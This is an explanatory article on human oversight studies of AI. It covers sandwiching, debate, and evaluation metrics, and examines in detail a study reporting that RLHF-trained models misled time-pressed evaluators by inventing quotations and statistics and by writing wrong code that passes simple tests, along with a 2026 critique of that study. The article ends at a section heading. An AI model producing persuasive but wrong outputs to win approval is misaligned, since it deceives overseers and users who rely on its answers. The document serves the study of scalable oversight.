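# Human evaluators in AI oversight studies: recruitment, training, single exposure and blinding

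## What a human oversight study measures

A human oversight study is an experiment in which people, called evaluators, judge the outputs of an AI system, and researchers who already have the correct answers score those judgements. An evaluator reads a model's answer to a question, or a program the model wrote, and decides whether it is right. The researchers compare this verdict with a gold label, the answer that the study treats as correct. They want to learn how often evaluators catch wrong outputs and what makes them miss one. The model's own score can be computed from the gold labels without evaluators.

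### Why researchers use questions with known answers

These studies ask people to judge answers that an answer key could check because most real uses of AI have no answer key. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that oversight of a system in use often consists of one person accepting or rejecting a single answer. If that person approves faulty work, nothing distinguishes the approval from a correct one, and the mistake may surface much later or never. Oversight becomes harder as models become more capable. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. A study with hidden gold labels puts evaluators in roughly the position of those supervisors, but lets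 the researchers see afterwards which approvals were mistakes. Human approval alone would not reveal this, because a model that had only become better at looking right would appear to have improved.

Many of these studies follow a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. The model is more capable at the task than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group supervises the model without help from the more capable group, whose judgement is then used as the standard. Cotra's examples include people who cannot code overseeing a coding model, with software engineers setting the standard, and people who barely know French overseeing a translation model. Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by using the gold labels of existing test sets in place of the experts. Researchers can also create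 the ability gap artificially, by giving evaluators too little time to read a text or by withholding it. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses the design, and measures how well an oversight method works by the gap between the results of non-expert and expert supervision.

A human oversight study is a trial run for real oversight, and its results can mislead. A task needs a clear right answer before anyone can write its gold label, but much of the work that people will want to hand to AI has no such answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) calls it unclear whether the main proposals for scalable oversight work on fuzzy research tasks like these. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI lab using such oversight protocols in production, so there is no record of practical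 use to check the studies against.

### RLHF, debate and consultancy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model using people's ratings of its outputs. A second model learns to predict the ratings, and training then pushes the first model towards outputs that the second one scores highly. If the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training rewards outputs that sound true, even if they are false.

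In a debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers before an evaluator, called a judge. Researchers hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, so that an opponent will expose it. In a consultancy, a single adviser argues for one assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, designed consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which an unreliable expert advises someone who cannot check the answer, with no opponent to object. Their judges had not read the short story each question was about, and saw only the advisers' arguments and the quotations the advisers chose to reveal. With human advisers, judges reached the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. With the language model GPT-4 as the adviser, the researchers found no difference between the formats. A later experiment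 with claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), did find a difference with AI advisers. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debates to 70.1% after them, but fell from 61.4% before the consultancies to 60.0% after them.

### Counting the mistakes

Reporting only accuracy, the obvious measure for such results, can hide a lot. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 of them correctly, and an evaluator judges all 100 answers.

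| | Evaluator approves | Evaluator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is right | 51 | 9 | 60 |
| Output is wrong | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 67 | 33 | 100 |

Four measures come out of this table:

- Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the gold label. Here it is 51 plus 24 out of 100, or 75%.
- The error rate is the remainder, 25%.
- The approval rate is the share of all outputs that the evaluator calls correct, 67%.
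- The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator approves: 16 out of 40, or 40%.

The false positive rate is the number of wrong answers the evaluator approved divided by the total number of wrong answers. It differs from the share of approved answers that are wrong, which here is 16 of 67, or 24%. A reader who confuses the two will misjudge the evaluator.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) reports the approval rate, the error rate and the false positive rate alongside the model's correctness, the share of its outputs that are right. Reporting them together is useful because an evaluator's accuracy depends partly on the model's correctness. Suppose the same evaluator judges a weaker model that gets only 20 of 100 questions right, and still approves 85% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. The evaluator's accuracy drops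 from 75% to 65% only because the mix of right and wrong answers has changed.

The approval rate has a similar problem. If it rises while correctness stays flat, evaluators may be approving more wrong outputs, or they may have stopped rejecting correct ones. Telling these apart requires both the false positive rate and the share of correct outputs approved.

### Agreement is not truth

All of these measures depend on gold labels, which cost money to produce. A cheaper check is to ask several people the same question and see whether they agree. This tests reliability, which is how far the verdicts would agree if the same evaluator or others repeated the judging. It does not test validity, which is how far the verdicts support the researchers' conclusions.

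Suppose ten evaluators check a program that sorts lists. Each runs two or three short lists through it, sees the right result and approves the program. None of them tries a list with repeated entries, on which the program fails. All ten are wrong to approve it, even though they agree perfectly and would probably approve it again in a second round a month later.

Real data show a milder form of this. In a pilot by Wen and colleagues, programming evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. Their verdicts correlated with one another at 0.63, but with the gold labels at only 0.49. Evaluators who take the same shortcuts make the same mistakes, which then count as agreement. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) point out in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that people who label data can agree while all misreading a concept in the same way. They reviewed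 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation projects, and found that teams still rely on agreement as their main sign of quality, partly because it is easy to calculate.

Gold labels can be wrong, though, and the study will then mark down an evaluator who was right. Several oversight studies use QuALITY, a set of reading questions about long passages, in which the correct choice is the one that three to five readers settled on without a time limit. In APPS, a set of programming problems, a program counts as correct if it passes all the tests supplied with the problem, 34 on average. Both procedures are more careful than a hurried evaluator, but still fallible.

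### Sensitivity and criterion

Even with perfect gold labels, a false positive rate may fall because the evaluator has become better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, or because the evaluator has started to approve fewer outputs of both kinds. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, separates these two explanations. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people overseeing AI.

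In the theory, each output gives the evaluator an impression of how correct it is. Right outputs look more correct on average, but impressions vary, so some wrong outputs look more correct than some right ones. The evaluator approves any output that looks more correct than a certain threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity is the difference between the average impressions of right and wrong outputs, in units of the spread of impressions within each group.

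Two rates are enough to estimate both. Let H be the share of right outputs that the evaluator approves, and F the false positive rate. Then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

where d' (read "d-prime") is sensitivity, c is the criterion, and z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which turns a share into a number of standard deviations. For instance, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.80) is about 0.84. A d' of zero means that the evaluator cannot tell right from wrong at all. A negative c belongs to someone who approves readily, a positive c to someone strict. The formulas assume that the impressions of right and wrong outputs scatter equally widely and follow a bell curve.

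Suppose an evaluator approves 80% of right outputs and 50% of wrong ones. Sensitivity is 0.84 − 0 = 0.84, and the criterion is −0.42. After training, the evaluator approves 66% of right outputs and 33% of wrong ones. Since z(0.66) is about 0.41 and z(0.33) about −0.44, sensitivity is now 0.85, almost unchanged, while the criterion has moved from −0.42 to 0.01. The evaluator became stricter but no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. False positives fell by a third, but the evaluator now rejects 34% of right outputs, up from 20%.

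Researchers have found roughly this with *Bad News*, a game meant to train players to recognise fake news. According to *Re-examining the bad news game*, studies that measure scepticism separately from the ability to tell true headlines from false ones often find that players become more sceptical, but usually not better at telling them apart. Two recent studies did report an improvement in that ability, but the effects were negligible.

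The line can also move the other way. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science articles. The researchers had deliberately made about 30% of these facts wrong. One group could open the full article, one saw three retrieved passages, and one saw an explanation by a language model. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but approval rates did. Given the 30% share of wrong answers, each group's average accuracy and approval rate are enough to estimate the other columns of the table.

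| Support shown | Accuracy | Approval rate | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 85.7% | 71.5% | 91% | 26% | 2.0 | −0.35 |
| Three passages | 83.1% | 64.7% | 84% | 19% | 1.9 | −0.07 |
| Model's explanation | 80.8% | 86.5% | 98% | 60% | 1.8 | −1.15 |

People who read the model's explanation approved well over half of the wrong answers. Their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, was only a little lower than that of people who didn't read it. Mostly, they were more willing to approve answers in general, which reduced their accuracy only slightly because most of the answers were right.

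A shift in criterion can still matter, and a neutral criterion is not necessarily the best one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out the standard result that the best criterion depends on how common errors are and how harmful each kind of mistake is. A hospital that fears one missed error more than ten needless rejections should want strict evaluators. But people can also be too strict. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets and examined cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's. People switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. That corresponds to a d' of only about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, in a collection where the AI was right 77% of the time.

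Some studies count the rejection of a wrong output as the "hit", which reverses the sign of c. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does this in its study of language models as overseers, so a negative c there marks a suspicious overseer. Also, z is infinite for rates of 0 or 1, which occur easily with few items. For example, an evaluator who approves none of eight wrong outputs has an F of zero. The usual correction adds one half to the count and one to the total, giving 0.5/9, or about 6%.

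### What a study has to establish about its evaluators

H and F measure how particular people perform under particular conditions. Cotra's 2021 proposal listed the choice of judges, their training and how much practice they get among the details she expected to affect how well oversight works. Researchers have to answer several questions about the evaluators before anyone can treat a false positive rate as a fact about AI oversight.

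- Who are the evaluators? Sandwiching only works if they really are weaker than the model or the specialists, and weak in the way that the study intends.
- Is the work their own? If an evaluator pastes the question into a chatbot, the study measures the chatbot.
- Can they do the task? A d' near zero may mean that the outputs were very convincing, or that the evaluator could not read the code.
- What did they learn beforehand? Practice can raise sensitivity. It can also just move the line, as the *Bad News* results suggest.
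- What had they already seen? Someone who judged another answer to the same question an hour ago may remember how it came out.
- What did the researchers tell them? An evaluator who knows that an answer comes from the newer model may lean towards approval before reading a word of it.

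## One study in full: does RLHF teach models to mislead evaluators?

In 2025, at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Wen and colleagues reported that ordinary RLHF makes a model more convincing without making it more correct. Their study is useful to examine in full because they screened their evaluators, gave them practice, never showed anyone a question twice and hid which model had written each answer. However, there were serious faults in how they trained the models, according to a critique published in 2026.

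### Training the models

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards: true correctness, the verdict of a human evaluator working under time pressure, and the automatic score that replaces human verdicts during training because collecting them for every output would be too expensive. They worried that a model would learn to score well without being correct, and that the same outputs would also fool people. The outputs might not fool people, though, because a model can game a crude score with outputs that anyone would immediately reject, as one earlier summarisation model did with barely readable summaries.

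For the reading task (QuALITY), the researchers started from Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, and taught it to imitate 531 answers and arguments from the debate study by Michael and colleagues. This "initial model" is the baseline. They then trained it further with RLHF in two separate versions:

- The task-specific version used a reward model that had learned from human verdicts on answers and arguments about QuALITY stories, which Khan and colleagues had collected for a 2024 debate experiment.
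- The general version used a reward model that had learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two models' replies and pick the better one.

For the programming task (APPS), the researchers first trained Deepseek-Coder-7B to imitate correct solutions. They had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests supplied with each problem, to imitate the simple tests that evaluators had written in the pilot. This score correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with one another. The programming model's training used no human ratings, which is unusual for RLHF.

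### The evaluators and their task

The researchers hired 45 people through the freelance platform Upwork for the reading questions. All were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. For the programs, the researchers hired 20 students with Python experience, mainly from computer science and electronic engineering. Everyone judged ten practice items, which is a short test of skill. The researchers reviewed their verdicts, their written reasons and, for programs, the tests they had tried. They dropped readers with very low accuracy, particularly those who agreed blindly with the model. They also dropped programmers who submitted ChatGPT-style answers, or who tested a program with badly formatted input and then blamed the program. That left 35 readers and 10 programmers.

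In the main study, readers saw a question, two answers, the passage, and the model's choice with an argument for it. One answer was correct, and the other was the wrong choice that got the most votes when the dataset was built. Readers had three minutes, and the passages average about 5,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that models process). Most people can't read nearly that much in three minutes, so readers had to search the passage for evidence. Programmers had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own inputs.

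Evaluators reported their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The researchers counted anything above 50% as approval and everything else as rejection. An answer of 50%, or "unsure", was therefore scored as right when the output was wrong and as a mistake when the output was correct. The pay scheme for evaluating programs discouraged this answer.

The researchers assigned questions to evaluators at random and never gave anyone the same question twice, because it might be easier to judge the second time. Each evaluator could judge outputs from both the initial and the trained model, without knowing which model had written them. For programs, the interface also blocked copying, to stop evaluators from pasting code into ChatGPT.

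### Choosing and weighting the questions

Each comparison used 250 questions. Wen and colleagues drew 200 from cases where the initial and trained models were both right or both wrong, balanced between the two, and 50 from cases where only one model was right. This gave them many pairs of answers that matched in correctness, but a different mix from what a random sample of questions would produce. They corrected for this by reweighting the verdicts according to how they had sampled the questions.

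A made-up example shows what reweighting does. Suppose evaluators approve 80% of a model's outputs where both models are right, 40% where both are wrong, and 60% where the models differ. If the sample contains 100, 100 and 50 questions of these kinds, the raw approval rate is 60%. But suppose that in the full dataset both models are right on only 25% of questions, both are wrong on 55%, and they differ on 20%. The reweighted rate is then

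0.25 × 80% + 0.55 × 40% + 0.20 × 60% = 54%.

The researchers computed the false positive rate only on questions that both models got wrong. Otherwise, if the trained model failed on different questions from the initial one, its mistakes might be harder to spot because the questions were harder. The comparison is very clean for the reading task, where each question has only two answers, so both models must be defending the same wrong one and only their arguments differ. It is less clean for programming, since two wrong programs can fail in different ways and to different degrees.

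### More approval, more mistakes

Evaluators approved the trained models' outputs more often in all three comparisons, but correctness hardly changed. The table shows Wen and colleagues' results, with the change in approval in percentage points.

| Task and reward | Approval | Error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
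| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than random guessing. The two reading rows start from false positive rates almost six percentage points apart, even though both begin with the same initial model. This is probably because the two trained models fail on different questions, so the comparisons use different samples. The gap shows how much these rates depend on the questions.

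Did evaluators get worse at telling right from wrong, or did they just become more willing to approve? The reported changes are enough to work this out. Let A be the approval rate, E the error rate and C the model's correctness. A wrong output that an evaluator approves counts towards both A and E. A right output counts towards C, and also towards either A (if approved) or E (if rejected). The right outputs therefore cancel out of A + E − C, and

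share of all outputs that are wrong but approved = (A + E − C) / 2.

Wen and colleagues report that, with the general reward, correctness fell by 1.8 points while the evaluators' error rate rose by 7.4 points and approval rose by 9.4. The share of outputs that were wrong but approved therefore rose by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3 points, which accounts for almost all of the rise in approval. If correctness was flat in the programming task, the same calculation gives about 14 more wrong programs approved per hundred and no more right ones. For the task-specific reward, it gives about 11 more wrong answers approved per hundred and 5 fewer right ones.

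In signal detection terms, the evaluators lost sensitivity. A shift in their criterion alone would have led them to approve more correct outputs as well.

### Could the evaluators themselves explain the result?

A few easily misled evaluators could have produced these averages, so Wen and colleagues compared each evaluator's error rates on the initial and trained models. The rate was higher on the trained model for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming. They then ran a paired t-test, which gives the probability of an average difference at least this large if the true difference were zero. The p-values were 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049, respectively. The programming result is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05 and comes from ten people.

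The programmers put no less effort into evaluating the trained model's programs than the initial model's. They spent 558 seconds on average on a program from the trained model and 540 on one from the initial model, and they wrote slightly more tests, with more variety, for the trained model's programs. The evidence is weaker for the readers, who used the full three minutes for both models, so their time could not have revealed a difference in effort.

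As a control, the researchers also trained models directly on the gold labels and had people judge the outputs on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and false positives increased much less than with the imperfect rewards, which supports the idea that flaws in the reward taught the other models to mislead. On the reading task, however, the control model learned to pick the right answer but wasn't rewarded for arguing well for it, and its weak explanations led many evaluators to answer "unsure". Since "unsure" counts as rejection, this alone would hold down the false positive rate.

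### How the wrong outputs misled people

Evaluators' written reasons gave the researchers some idea of what had changed. In the reading task, both models invented evidence, but what the initial model invented was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. It also contradicted itself, in one case switching from one answer to the other by the end of its argument. The trained model argued consistently for its choice and gave more plausible quotations. In an argument about open-access publishing, it made up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

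Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five tests an evaluator tried, whereas those from the initial model typically failed the first. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, which made the mistake harder to find by reading the code, so evaluators relied more on their tests. In one pair, the evaluator rejected the initial model's program, which passed 58.3% of the tests supplied with the problem, and approved the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8%.

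Some carry-over from training to human evaluators is expected in the programming result, because the researchers chose a reward that resembled the evaluators' habits. They rewarded the model for programs that passed simple tests, then gave its programs to people who check programs with simple tests. The model never saw the evaluators' own tests, though, so it did learn something that carried over to real people.

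### Details the researchers do not report

The rule against repeats covered questions, but Wen and colleagues do not mention whether it also covered passages. QuALITY has several questions for each passage, and two of the examples printed in the paper are about open-access journals. An evaluator who saw a passage for the second time would have had three more minutes with it than someone new to it. Random assignment should spread this advantage over both models, so it probably adds noise more than it favours either model.

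The researchers also do not say which model wrote the outputs for the ten practice items. This could matter more, because if it was the initial model, evaluators would be better prepared for its typical mistakes than for the trained model's, which would exaggerate the difference between the two. The researchers also do not say whether evaluators learned the right answers after practising. If they did not, the practice would mostly have taught them to use the interface.

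The number of verdicts per output is also missing. The whole human study took 150 hours. At three minutes per reading question and just over nine per program, one verdict on each output in the three main comparisons would take about 126 hours, so there cannot have been many second verdicts.

### The 2026 critique

These gaps all concern the evaluators, but the most serious objection concerns what happened before they saw any outputs. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on the study and began by rerunning its code for the reading task with the general reward (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2026). At first they got the same result, with the reward rising during training while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter, A or B depending on the model, in about 98% of answers. The initial model supplied with the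 code already chose B 88.5% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues traced this to the training inputs. To save space, the code cut off each story after a few hundred tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. They used the language model GPT-4o to check whether the remaining text was enough to answer the question, and in about 86 to 88% of examples it was not. The model being trained could therefore only guess an answer in most cases and make up an argument for it.

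The reward model received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but none of the story. It could reward an argument for sounding right, but it could not check a quotation. The human evaluators had the whole passage. Wen and colleagues list the reward model's inputs in an appendix table, but they do not mention the cuts to the stories anywhere.

The programming task had a milder version of the problem. Chandna and colleagues estimate that the code cut off about 35% of the problem descriptions. It also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which they suggest may have pushed the model towards dense code that would be harder for evaluators to read.

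They then corrected the reading setup for the general reward by giving both the model and the reward model the full story. This required a newer model, Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering instead of afterwards. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original study it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. With the story available, the model could earn reward by answering correctly.

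The correction changed several things at once, so Chandna and colleagues ran a further test with the new model and prompts but the old, shortened inputs. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the pattern that had worried them, rising reward with falling accuracy, did not return. This is hard to reconcile with their summary, where they attribute that pattern entirely to the missing text. The missing text seems to explain why the model failed to learn the task, but the older model or its prompts must have contributed to the decline in accuracy. The original claim also doesn't require accuracy to fall, because a model whose accuracy stays at chance while its arguments become more persuasive would still mislead people.

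They had too little computing power to test more, since each run used eight high-end graphics processors for about three days. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the task-specific reward, although they expect the same faults to affect that reward.

### The reply, and what is left of the claim

Chandna and colleagues raised these problems with the original researchers, who replied that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They described the study as a "model organism", meaning a model in which researchers deliberately create the conditions for a problem to study it. They had wanted to simulate flawed supervision, since people with little time cannot check a long article for every answer they rate. They said they had not prompted the model to deceive or rewarded deception as such. They also said that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that companies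 with less computing power than the leading labs may still face this constraint.

The point about busy raters is partly reasonable, but a person with three minutes can at least look for a quoted sentence in the passage. The first author also pointed to earlier debate experiments whose judges did not see the full story. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help, such as a tool that marked which quotations were genuine, whereas the reward model had no such help.

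The "model organism" description is harder to reconcile with the paper. Wen and colleagues distinguished their work there from studies that provoke deception with unusual methods, and wrote that the deception in theirs arose from "standard, innocuous practices". After the exchange, at least one reader objected that other researchers had cited the study as a natural example because of such statements. The effect of the omissions matters more than whether they were deliberate. Pairing a reward model that has no access to the evidence with a model that mostly lacks it too does not represent ordinary RLHF well.

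The human verdicts are still good evidence of how convincing those particular models were, because the evaluators compared two sets of outputs without knowing which was which and approved wrong answers from the trained models far more often. But the verdicts can't explain why one model became more convincing than the other, which is a question about training. Better screening, hiding the source or adding more readers would not have revealed that the stories were cut.

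Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human approval can reward misleading people, but they argue that this experiment shows little about how often, or how strongly, it happens in standard training. Their own corrected run measured only accuracy. The corrected model was still wrong on 28% of questions, and nobody in the exchange tested how convincing those wrong answers were. To find out, researchers would have to show evaluators those answers alongside wrong answers from the same model before RLHF.

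## Who is recruited, and on what terms

That missing comparison would need new evaluators, and its result would depend partly on who they were and how the researchers hired them. In a discussion below their post on using AI to assist human raters, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues list time pressure, expertise, background and incentives among the conditions under which people can misjudge even what follows from their own values. Researchers settle all four when they recruit, usually before anyone has seen an output.

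### Where evaluators come from

Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an open market for small paid tasks, was the first platform researchers widely used to find participants online. Amazon does very little to screen workers. According to *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation*, the main check is how often earlier clients rejected a worker's results. But academic researchers usually have to pay everyone who finishes a study, even if their answers are poor, so an inattentive worker or a bot can keep a good record.

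Participant panels such as Prolific and CloudResearch's Connect cater to researchers, who decide whom to invite using the answers people give about themselves when they register. This makes unusual groups easy to find, but the answers are self-reported. *The Pluses and Pitfalls of Online Research*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a team at Vanderbilt University that tried to recruit twins online and found that most of the pairs were not twins. Panels also attract regular participants, and *Testing the testing effect on prolific* lists "professional participants", who know the standard experimental tricks, among the known problems of online samples.

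On a freelance platform such as Upwork, researchers hire individuals under contract and can try them out first. For the larger of the two experiments in *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom. All of them had completed a miniature version of the task, and a project manager or the lead researcher had judged them punctual, committed and cooperative. They then answered 48 questions over several weeks and recorded their screens as they worked. The researchers allowed substitutes, however, and at least one freelancer passed the task on to someone else.

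Data-labelling companies supply workers from a standing workforce. Bowman and colleagues hired their ten participants through one such company, Surge AI, and left qualification, training and payment to its staff. This saves researchers a lot of effort and brings in people who are used to the work, but the researchers know only what the company tells them about how participants were selected.

Students are easy to reach through universities, and their degree subject is some evidence of skill. Wen and colleagues found most of their programmers this way. Working professionals are expensive, and in the studies discussed here they mostly help write or check the gold labels. Recchia and colleagues, for example, had experts in each field verify the answers to their questions but did not use those experts as evaluators.

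### What comparisons of data quality show

MTurk does badly in most of the recent comparisons. *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research* measured attention, comprehension and honesty. Without filters, only Prolific provided good data on all measures. With filters, CloudResearch did too, but MTurk's data remained poor. The worst data came from people who called MTurk their main source of income but spent only a few hours a week on it. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (2023) compared five sources and found that people from Prolific and CloudResearch passed more attention checks than people from MTurk, the survey company Qualtrics or an undergraduate pool. Kay (2025) based the conclusion in the title *Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk* on a simpler test. Participants from Connect, Prolific and MTurk rated 27 pairs of contradictory statements,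 such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk", which no attentive person should endorse together.

Some of this evidence comes from interested parties. OConnel et al. (2025), in the *Graduate Student Journal of Psychology*, point out that Prolific funded two of the studies that ranked it first. CloudResearch, which recruits from MTurk's workers, sponsored a reply that favoured MTurk.

A bigger limitation for oversight studies is that these comparisons mostly test whether people read and answer a questionnaire properly. Someone can pass every attention check and still be unable to find a bug. The questionnaires are also short. *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data* used 16 or 20 real questions and five "catch" questions, and acknowledges that so many checks in such a short survey may have kept people alert. An evaluator who judges arguments for several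 hours has more time to get bored. The 2023 comparison also left out freelancers and vendors' workforces, which oversight studies often use for longer work.

The comparisons are therefore a good reason to avoid MTurk, but they provide little evidence about whether Prolific, Upwork or a vendor would supply better evaluators.

### Whom the evaluators stand for

The right source also depends on whose judgement the study is meant to predict. Most online samples are a weak basis for predicting the public's. *Comparing Health Survey Data Cost and Quality* distinguishes convenience panels, which anyone can join, from probability-based panels such as Ipsos's KnowledgePanel, which invites people selected to represent a population. Convenience panels are much cheaper, and oversight studies that recruit online generally use them or something similar. Replacing one convenience sample with another can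 change participants' ages as well as their attentiveness. The MTurk workers in the catch-question study were over 30 on average, and those with Amazon's "Master" status over 40, whereas college students are around 20.

If a study is about RLHF, its participants should resemble the paid raters whose judgments train the models. A vendor's workforce is a close match, provided the researchers also copy the raters' pay, instructions and time per item. A careful freelancer given 20 minutes per question would probably make RLHF look safer than it is.

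Studies cannot yet recruit experts who oversee a model that knows more than any expert, so sandwiching uses an analogy in which a lay person checking a model's answer about surgery stands for a surgeon checking a much better model. The analogy preserves the gap in knowledge, but lay people also lack habits that an expert would still have, such as knowing which sources to trust and where to look for mistakes, so they may do worse in this respect than future experts would. They are probably not unusual in trusting the model too much, though. Recchia and colleagues expect that even highly trained judges may assume a model is competent, since otherwise nobody would be paying them to evaluate it.

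### Evaluators who already know the answers

In 2022, in one of the first sandwiching experiments, Bowman and colleagues found that some of their evaluators were at least as strong as the model. They assigned five people to each of two tasks. One task used exam questions from MMLU, a test set that ranges from school subjects to professional exams, and the other used QuALITY reading questions with a five-minute limit. Participants answered 100 questions with help from a chat model and another 100 without it.

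On each task, one person working alone scored far higher than the other four, with 84% against 57% on the exam questions and 89% against 49% on the reading questions. Both also beat the model. The researchers could not rule out cheating, but from their other contact with the two, they thought one was exceptionally good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. They left both out of the results.

| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
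|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model beat both the model alone and people alone by a wide margin, which was encouraging for such a simple method. Bowman and colleagues dropped the two high scorers, which is easy to defend because the design requires people who lack something the model can supply. But as they admit, this also removed the participants whom the model was least likely to help. Testing unaided skill before the study, with a cut-off fixed in advance, would have screened out highly skilled people without a decision that depended on the results.

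The four people who remained on the exam task still knew a lot. They scored 57% on four-choice questions, where guessing would have given them 25%. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in the conference version of *Confirmation Bias*, suggest that they may have done well with a very simple strategy: answer the question themselves if they knew the answer, and otherwise accept the model's.

A rough calculation shows how far that strategy could go. Someone who knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest will score k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 57.2% implies that k is about 43%. Suppose this person leaves the other 57% of the questions to a model that is right 57.2% of the time. Together they score

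0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 76%,

and the observed figure was 75.4%. The calculation assumes that people can tell what they know, and that the model does equally well on the questions they know and the ones they don't. The second assumption is generous, since both probably find the same questions easy. So the calculation does not prove that participants worked this way. But it does show that they could have got this result without ever catching the model in a mistake.

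For the reading questions, the same calculation gives 72%, about five points below the observed result. Participants could not have known the stories' contents beforehand, and they reported asking the model for quotations and then looking them up in the text, which is much closer to real checking.

Recchia and colleagues looked for signs of the simple strategy in the transcripts. On the exam questions, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly, and they did best when they sent none. The pattern also appeared in a replication with a stronger model, but not in the reading task. It fits the idea that people answered what they knew and deferred on the rest, but it would also appear if hard questions led to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The original transcripts came from only four people, and the statistical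 tests count each of the roughly 400 conversations separately, so they probably overstate the strength of the evidence.

The suspicion matters even without proof, because the benefit would fade as models improve. A person's knowledge improves the result only where the model lacks that knowledge.

### Questions that nobody in the sample can answer

Recchia and colleagues therefore designed an experiment in which prior knowledge would be of little use. They chose questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language that very few people speak. They had planned to admit only Prolific users who had taken an earlier reasoning test and had no professional experience in law or medicine and no knowledge of Lojban. They dropped this plan after a 20-person pilot because too many of those eligible had dropped out. Instead, they opened the study to almost any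 Prolific user in the United Kingdom with a computer and a good approval rating, and relied on the difficulty of the questions.

The 192 participants each answered four two-choice questions. On their own, they were right 55% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. They then talked to GPT-3.5, which had been right on exactly three of each person's four questions when the researchers asked it directly. With its help, participants were right 71% of the time, significantly below the 75% they would have reached by always accepting its original answer.

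In the paper, the model's original answer was wrong on 192 questions, one per participant, and participants got 72 of these (38%) right. To score 71% overall, they must have been right on about 82% of the questions the model got right. Out of every hundred questions, they therefore corrected about nine of the model's wrong answers and gave wrong answers to about thirteen that it had answered correctly. They had some ability to tell good answers from bad ones, but too little to justify overruling a model that was right three times out of four.

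Some of the rescues were luck. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model gave the correct answer during the conversation after giving the wrong one before. In 40 others, participants drew out contradictions, pieced the answer together from what the model told them, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that is consistently wrong or competently deceptive.

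The researchers also worried that Prolific participants had not tried hard enough, so they recruited freelancers on Upwork for the larger experiment. The freelancers saw an answer written by GPT-4, again right 75% of the time, and then had about 20 minutes to research each question online. Half of them also got a list from GPT-4 of things to look up. The group with the list was right on 73% of questions and the group without it on 74%, not a significant difference. Although the freelancers were more committed and had more time and internet access, they still did no better than if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer.

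Some of the freelancers had relevant experience. Of 116 people, including ten in an extra group that worked without AI, 16 reported professional experience in medicine and ten in law, and three had learned an invented language. Recchia and colleagues included this experience in their statistical model and found no significant effect, though with such small numbers they could easily have missed one.

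### Recruiting people for what they believe

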